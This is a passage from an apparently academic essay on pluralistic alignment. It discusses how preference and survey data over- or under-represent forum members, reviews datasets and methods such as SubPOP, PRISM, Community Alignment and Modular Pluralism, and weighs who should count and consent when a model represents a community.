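A model can also match a community's overall preferences while misrepresenting the groups within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) describes two equally large groups, one preferring an answer 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still gets the overall rate of 50% right. A researcher who has weighted the data should therefore check the model's answers for each group separately.

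**Random invitation** can close more of the silence gap, because it reaches people who would never volunteer. The researcher needs a list of members that includes the silent ones, which usually only the platform has. Some people will still refuse. Suppose 35% of members prefer A. If 30% of them accept the invitation and 27% of the others do, A's share among participants is 10.5 / (10.5 + 17.55), or 37%. Payment can help by attracting people with little interest in the subject, though in the field experiment it made participation only modestly more equal.

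If a random sample includes too few people from a small group, the researcher can oversample and reweight them, as with the heavy posters in the test proposed earlier. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies how to divide a limited budget for human feedback among different kinds of people. Its method requires developers to state how much priority each group should have, a choice that a company leaves unstated when it hires whoever is available.

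### Biased samples and survey answers

Two experiments with survey data suggest how much the choice of sample matters. Holtdirk and colleagues fine-tuned models on survey data from German students, Thuringians or unemployed people, and also tested whether weighting could correct these samples. They gave more weight to respondents who resembled the wider electorate, then retrained three standard statistical methods. The results hardly changed for two of the methods. When the third was trained on students, the share of the national vote it assigned to the wrong party rose from 35% to 41%, though the uncertainty was large enough that weighting may have made no difference.

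One likely reason is that students differ from other voters in ways the survey did not record, so a student doesn't vote like a non-student of the same age, income and religion.

Fine-tuned language models performed better with the student sample, as described earlier, but their errors still reflected their training data. Models trained on data from Thuringians overestimated the vote for the centre-right Christian Democrats, whose voters were overrepresented in that sample, and underestimated the vote for the Greens. Models trained on data from unemployed people predicted too many non-voters.

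With random samples, the fine-tuned model clearly beat the standard methods when it learned from roughly 5% to 40% of the respondents. The standard methods caught up at around 80%. A forum that can survey only a small random group of members might therefore benefit from fine-tuning a language model on their answers. But all the samples came from a face-to-face survey, so the experiment can't show how well any method represents people who refuse to take part.

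In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained language models on the survey answers of large groups. Their dataset, SubPOP, combines questions from two American survey programmes, one run by Pew Research Center and the other by NORC at the University of Chicago. For each question and each of 22 groups, such as people living in the South, the models learned the percentage who chose each answer. Those percentages come from surveys designed to represent the whole population, so they include people who never post and give no extra weight to those who post constantly.

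The researchers measured how far predicted answers would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. A move from "very likely" to "somewhat likely" counts for less than a move to "very unlikely". On about 500 Pew questions that the models had not trained on, they report that fine-tuning reduced this distance by 32–46% compared with the best alternative, but the results they list for the four models give reductions of 32–40%. On questions from the other survey programme, the listed results give reductions of 34–42%.

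On the Pew questions, the best model's distance from the real answers was 0.094, compared with 0.178 for spreading the answers evenly and 0.031 for a second sample of real people. The model was much better than guessing, but about three times as far off as another survey would be.

Suh and colleagues also tested a system that combines models fine-tuned on text from different communities. Its distance was 0.285, worse than giving every answer equal probability. The system named a group's most common answer more often than an ordinary model did, but it put too much probability on one answer, which is a serious fault when the group's members disagree.

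Fine-tuning improved predictions for all 22 groups, closing between 38% and 54% of the gap between the original model and a second human sample, perhaps because each group supplied the same amount of fine-tuning data. Predictions for age groups absent from that data improved by similar amounts. All of these groups were broad categories of Americans, and the original model's training data presumably included a great deal about them, so the results may not extend to the silent members of one forum.

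The amount of survey data required may be manageable. Using a quarter of the training set, or about 800 questions, produced 72–78% of the total improvement. That is far more questions than one person would answer, but a forum could give each member a random selection.

### What "representative" means in practice

PRISM and Meta's Community Alignment dataset were both built to include people whom earlier preference data had left out. Neither is a random sample of any particular system's users.

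Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific in late 2023 and paid them £9 an hour. Participants chose what to discuss with AI models, though some conversations had to concern their values or a controversial subject. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and the participant rated every reply on a sliding scale.

PRISM uses "representative" only for its British and American samples. Prolific matched these samples to simplified census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. Kirk and colleagues still found some imbalances, which they could only partly correct. In the other countries, they tried to balance the numbers of men and women. An American participant therefore represents people of a similar age, ethnicity and gender, but everyone in the sample had chosen to do paid online tasks.

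The participants agreed that models should be factual, fluent and helpful, and on average rated the importance of each between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were much more divided about whether a model should reflect their values, with an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. People also preferred different replies when they asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists.

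To find out how much the choice of raters matters, the researchers let small groups of participants pick a model for everyone. Groups of 10 or 20 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick one that the wider population rated poorly. Groups of 100 American men generally chose worse for the population than mixed groups did. Groups of 100 white Americans seemed to choose slightly better for the population as a whole but worse for people who weren't white, so a developer who looked only at the average rating would have preferred the all-white group.

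Americans chose even the most popular model only 45% of the time when they saw it alongside three others, so no model satisfied a majority. Better sampling can show how people's preferences differ, but it can't produce one answer that suits everyone.

Meta's researchers began with a separate survey of 15,000 people, 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited them to match each country's adults by age, gender, education and region, and by race in the United States. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four responses that expressed different values, such as religious or secular advice.

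Differences between countries were small, but people within every country disagreed substantially. The English responses of 21 language models were nearly all secular and focused on self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences.

However raters are chosen, they can't show a preference for values that none of the responses express. Among sets of four responses generated in the usual way, only 15% included one with traditional values. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model for four responses reflecting diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. A forum asking its members about moderation would need to show them both strict and lenient answers, even if almost all its posts favour one side.

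The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. A data-labelling company hired the participants at $28–90 an hour and told them to follow their own opinions rather than guess what the company wanted. The most active person completed 249 conversations, nearly ten times the median of 26. Even so, the average number of comparisons per person, 65, was close to the median of 67, so differences in how much people contributed are probably small.

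The researchers aimed to represent users of generative AI in each country, not all adults, and had trouble reaching even that narrower group. People over 55 struggled with the software and sometimes needed help by video call. The instructions were in English, which excluded many people in France, Italy, Brazil and India. In India, 69% of the annotators were men, and in the United States 77% had completed post-secondary education.

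The researchers then selected 2,215 people whose age, gender and ethnicity came close to the targets. They call this group "balanced" but warn against treating it as fully representative. Matching the demographics slightly increased the political imbalance. Among all the American annotators, 33% described themselves as left-leaning and 17% as right-leaning, compared with 34% and 15% in the balanced group.

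*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing survey instead of recruiting raters. The Integrated Values Survey covers nationally representative samples from 92 countries, interviewed mostly face to face. The researchers took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching national figures for age, sex and education. They used language models to turn each person's answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one response that fits the person's values and one that does not. This produced about 500,000 artificial comparisons, roughly 250 per respondent, which leaves little room for a volume gap.

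Training a model on one country's comparisons brought it closer to that country's scores on a separate measure of cultural values, with up to 27.7% less error than strong alternatives. People in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the trained models' responses more typical of their country than the comparison models' responses. Neither check fully represents the public, since the measure came from surveys of middle managers and the judges came from Prolific.

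A community could do the same with a random survey of its own members, including those who never post. However, the survey records only short answers, and a language model supplies the situations and arguments. Agarwal and colleagues gave the model each respondent's demographic profile, which may encourage stereotypes, although they checked examples by hand. On a forum, members who never post could review the artificial responses before training, since a model told that they oppose a proposal may still give the wrong reasons.

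## Using community models to serve groups with different values

Even a perfectly representative sample of people's preferences doesn't settle what an AI system should do when people disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three options. The system could present several views (Overton pluralism), answer from whichever perspective a user asks for (steerable pluralism), or give each answer roughly as often as people hold it (distributional pluralism). Each option requires something different from a model of a community.

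### Three kinds of pluralism

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, or one answer that combines them. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues consider an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. If asked whether a forum should ban political posts, the model might present the cases for a full ban, a partial ban and no ban.

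A community model used for this purpose has to express the less common views as well as the popular ones, but it doesn't need to get their proportions right. Wu and Bodhwani suggest scoring answers on coverage, the share of people's views that appear in the answer, and validity, the share of views in the answer that people hold. Validity is needed because a model can raise its coverage just by listing more views. An Overton answer can give a fringe view as much space as a popular one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, but the model then needs accurate proportions.

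A steerable model answers from the perspective of a group or value that the user names. It has to represent that group faithfully, including any divisions within it. Describing a community in a prompt is often not enough. When choosing among about four comments, the best model that Lin and Wei tested picked the community's favourite only 40% of the time, and accuracy was lower for subreddits with fewer subscribers. Accuracy also may not show how well a model follows a group's values. In one domain, *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found similar accuracy among models that differed greatly in how well they followed an organization's values. A model could give a community's usual answer for reasons its members would reject, then get the next question wrong.

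A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as the population it represents. Sorensen and colleagues suggest training on more of a population's text, but training on a forum's text would make the model match the views in the posts rather than those of the members. Training the model further to be an assistant can also worsen the match. For Google's Gemma, the distance from Americans' survey answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52 after this training, where 0 is a perfect match.

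### Consulting a pool of community models

*Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) presents one system for all three purposes. A large general model uses the output of smaller models, each fine-tuned on one community's texts. The researchers made six of these by fine-tuning Mistral-7B, a small open model, on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news outlets and social media. The "communities" were therefore broad political camps, and half of the models were trained on journalists' writing.

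When a user asks a question, the community models write six comments on it. To present the range of views, the large model summarizes all the comments. To reflect a requested group or value, it picks the comment that fits best and bases its answer on that one.

To match a population, the large model considers the question six times, each time with a different comment, and records how probable it finds each answer. If dᵢ is the set of probabilities it gives after reading comment i, the final set is

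d = Σ wᵢdᵢ.

The weights wᵢ add up to 1. They might be the shares of Democrats, Republicans and independents among registered voters. This formula resembles the earlier one for a mixture of authors, except that the developer chooses how much weight each community gets. Within each community model, an author's weight still depends on how many posts they wrote.

In 2024, Feng and colleagues reported that the system increased the coverage of relevant values by 68.5% on average. With ChatGPT as the large model, it matched a demographic group's most common survey answer 56.4% of the time, compared with 53.1% for ChatGPT alone. It also came closer to the spread of survey answers in several countries. Developers could extend the system without retraining the large model. Adding a model trained on texts about Asian culture brought the answers 5.2% closer to those in Japan and India, and adding one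 for African culture brought them 6.7% closer to those in Nigeria and Kenya.

But on average, the final summary reflected only 51.2% of the community models' comments, and about a third of its sentences did not draw on any of them. The large model can therefore drop a community's view or add its own when it writes the summary.

Later tests were less favourable. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tested the system on health questions, such as whether to refuse a vaccine, and compared it with simply telling the large model to reflect diverse values. The simple instruction covered more values with all eight assistant models. With ChatGPT, it covered 32.2%, compared with 18.1% for the pool. The pool did relatively better at matching distributions of answers. The community models were trained on political news and Reddit, and may have had little to contribute on medical dilemmas.

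*Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) replaced the trained community models with invented characters. For each question, a language model made up six characters, such as a "Public Health Steward" who puts collective wellbeing first. On test cases from the 2024 study, with Llama 2 as the large model, the characters covered 30.0% of values, compared with 22.2% for the trained pool. They also did better at steering and at matching distributions, even though the method used no text from any community.

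In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained single small models instead of using a pool. They rewarded each model for covering more of the views on a reference list and for not repeating itself. Without the second reward, a model raised its coverage by writing longer and longer answers. One of the trained models, with only three billion parameters, scored 46.7 on average. A rebuilt version of Modular Pluralism scored 39.2, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.4 when told to give several views. On a separate benchmark, GPT-5.4 came first with 0.441, the best of the trained models scored 0.428, and Modular Pluralism scored 0.389.

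Methods that need fewer resources have therefore overtaken the pool of community models at listing views. This result is weaker evidence about how well each approach represents communities, because a language model wrote the reference views in the collection that Fu and colleagues used, and people only reviewed them. Feng and colleagues drew their coverage test from the same collection. An invented character might express such views better than a model of a real community does, but an invented parent can't show what the members of a particular parenting forum think.

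### A correct total from two wrong models

Combining community models can also hide their errors. Suppose two equally large communities are almost evenly split on a policy, but their models exaggerate each side's leaning.

| | Real members | Community models |
|---|---|---|
| Support in the first community | 55% | 85% |
| Support in the second community | 45% | 15% |
| Combined support | 50% | 50% |
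| Chance that two people from the same community disagree | 49.5% | 25.5% |
| Chance that one person from each community disagree | 50.5% | 74.5% |

The combined figure is exactly right, but the models show a 70-point gap between the communities when the real gap is 10 points. Members of the first community are almost as likely to disagree with one another as with members of the second, so the models overstate the disagreement between the communities and understate the disagreement within each.

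Errors this large could easily arise from the causes described earlier. If heavy posters raise support in the first community's posts from 55% to 65%, sampling one-word answers at a temperature of 0.36 would raise support in the model's answers to 85%. The reverse could happen in the second community.

These errors affect steering most. A user who asks for the first community's view gets "support" 85% of the time instead of 55%, and nothing offsets the error. Feng and colleagues' steering test, which is based on survey answers, would not detect this because it checks only whether the model's most probable answer matches the group's most common one, and both are "support".

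A system meant to match the whole population gets the right total here only because the communities are the same size and their models' errors are equal and opposite. If the first community had 80% of the people, real support would be 53%, but the models' combined figure would be 71%.

Exaggeration would appear to help Overton pluralism. If each model contributes one comment, both sides appear 74.5% of the time when the models exaggerate, compared with 50.5% when they are accurate, so the exaggerating models would score higher on coverage. The summary would usually contain both views but attribute each to the wrong group, since nearly half of each community disagrees with the comment written on its behalf. Overton pluralism is more vulnerable to omissions, because a view held only by silent members may never appear in any community model's comments.

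Wu and Bodhwani point out that changing the weights can't bring back a missing view, and that splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence. If a developer weights all models equally, adding a third left-leaning model to the original six raises the left's share from a third to 43%, even though no one's views have changed. Weighting communities by membership has a different problem, because people who belong to several subreddits count several times.

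Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, tested whether language models exaggerate the differences between countries. They had four models each simulate 300 people per country answering questions about social values or personality. For each set of answers, they calculated how far countries were from the average across countries, as a percentage of the real figure. This measure grows roughly with the square of the differences. When they increased the real differences by half, for example, the measure rose to 231–254%.

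When the prompt included only where a person was born and lived, the simulated figures were 184–501%, so the differences between countries were roughly 1.4 to 2.2 times as large as the real ones. With detailed personal profiles, the figures were 14–59%, so the differences were much too small. The detailed profiles mostly scored better on the usual measures of closeness to real answers, even though they made the countries look the most alike in every comparison.

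The profiles' traits didn't depend on the country, which probably explains some of the similarity. The study also tested prompts, not fine-tuning. But a prompt that names only a country is much like one that names only a subreddit, so developers who steer models this way should check for exaggeration. They also need to check each community separately, because the measure wouldn't change if two countries on opposite sides of the average swapped positions.

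### Should active members count for more?

So far we have treated the figure that counts every member equally as the correct one for a community. That choice is moral as well as statistical, and there is a serious case for giving active members more weight.

Active members do most of what keeps a forum going. They write the posts others come to read, answer newcomers' questions and enforce the rules. A forum could survive losing many of its silent readers, but it would soon end if all its active members left. On the view that a forum is something people do together, its values are the ones its members act on, and people who only read are more like an audience than members.

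Active members also tend to know the community better. A history forum's ban on short answers, for example, may seem pointless to anyone who hasn't seen the threads it prevents. Active members may care more, too, and counting everyone equally lets 900 people with a weak preference overrule 100 people for whom the forum is a large part of their lives.

These reasons justify some extra weight, but not the weights that come from counting posts. On the example forum used earlier, supporters of the proposal would win only if each heavy poster counted for more than 30 silent members. Pooling the posts gives silent members no weight at all. Post counts are also a poor measure of how much people care. Somebody with a rare disease may depend on a forum and read it every day without posting.

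One argument for counting members equally is that people who don't post may still care. They may fear a hostile response or have no time. Weighting by activity can also reward members for driving others away. If ten aggressive posters frighten fifty people into silence, their share of the posts rises, and a model trained on those posts represents their aggression as the community's norm. This objection holds even if the silenced members know less about the forum than the people who silenced them.

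The model also affects silent members. If it is used to choose which comments to hide, it changes what they read. If a journalist uses it to report what the community believes, readers will attribute that belief to all the members.

People may stay on a forum whose norms they dislike because it is the only good source of advice on a subject. This weakens the argument for favoring active members on the grounds that anyone who stays has accepted the norms. A better argument is that counting everyone equally gives a regular reader no more say than someone who joined yesterday to influence the result. Requiring a few months of regular reading would solve much of this problem without requiring anyone to post.

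Experienced members' knowledge is a better reason to give their views more weight on some questions than on others. They are better judges of whether an answer about medieval trade meets a history forum's standards, but they have no special authority on whether other members feel insulted. It makes sense to give them more weight in a model meant to write answers that meet those standards. Equal weight is easier to defend for a model that reports what members think or moderates what they all read.

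Even if every member counts equally, the choice of policy depends on how their ratings are combined. Sorensen and colleagues propose selecting a jury and stating openly how to combine its members' judgments. Suppose 100 active members rate strict moderation 4 out of 10 and lenient moderation 9, while 900 silent members rate strict moderation 7 and lenient moderation 6. Strict moderation has the higher average, 6.7 to 6.3. But lenient moderation is better for the least satisfied group, because its lowest rating is 6 instead of 4. Choosing on that basis gives the active minority the policy it prefers.

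A jury could also deliberately include more of the people a forum treats badly. Sorensen and colleagues suggest this for moderation tools, because under-represented users sometimes face extra harassment. The result would no longer describe average opinion, and the developer should disclose that.

### Describing a community and speaking for it

A developer who knows exactly what a community's members accept still has to decide whether a system should act on it. Gerard and Volkova treat the replies a community keeps as only a description of its norms in practice, and this description reflects the people "most able or willing to participate".

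The difference between describing a community's norms and answering in its members' voice matters most when those norms are harmful. Suppose members of an eating-disorder forum routinely encourage one another to fast. A model that describes this could help a doctor understand what a patient has been reading. A chatbot that answers as a member would could encourage someone who is already ill to stop eating, and a more accurate imitation would be more dangerous.

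Developers can set limits under each kind of pluralism. They can leave unsafe answers out of an Overton model and prevent a steerable model from adopting certain perspectives, such as hateful ones. A model that matches a population will repeat common views, even harmful ones, unless the developer removes them. Feng and colleagues warn that hateful fringe communities could use the system to gain better representation by adding a model trained on their own posts.

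Whoever sets the limits can use them against unpopular minorities. For example, doctors may see patients who distrust a standard treatment as dangerous, even though the patients may be partly right. A system can partly address this concern by reporting that patients hold a view, and why, without recommending that anyone act on it. This works less well for a steerable model, because users ask it to speak from the group's perspective.

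Harmful norms may also belong mainly to the people who post. Some silent members of the fasting forum may want tips, while others may want a way to recover. The posts can't show how many members are in each group, and asking them could cause harm. Gerard and Volkova avoided collecting explicit preferences from eating-disorder communities partly because doing so might re-traumatize people. They worked with clinical experts and had approval from an ethics board.

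Experts can judge whether a project is likely to hurt people, but they can't consent on the community's behalf, and it is hard to say who could. Members can agree to the use of their own posts but not to a model meant to represent everyone else. A platform's terms of service may provide legal permission even if nobody has discussed the question. Moderators understand the forum's risks and are easier to reach, but in the survey by Weld and colleagues they ranked democracy lower than other members did. A vote would show only the views of the people who took part.

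A randomly chosen group of members, including those who don't post, would have a better claim to decide, especially if it approved a specific use. Members might accept a study of their forum but reject a chatbot that speaks for it. The main objection is that few communities could organize such a group, so most projects would have to wait or stop.

One compromise is to let moderators refuse on the community's behalf but not give permission alone. Some subreddits' moderators removed He and colleagues' survey questions, and it would be hard to argue that those subreddits had agreed to a model that speaks for them. But moderators could also use a veto to hide members' disagreement with them. Their refusal should therefore count for more against a chatbot that speaks in the community's name than against research that describes its members' views.
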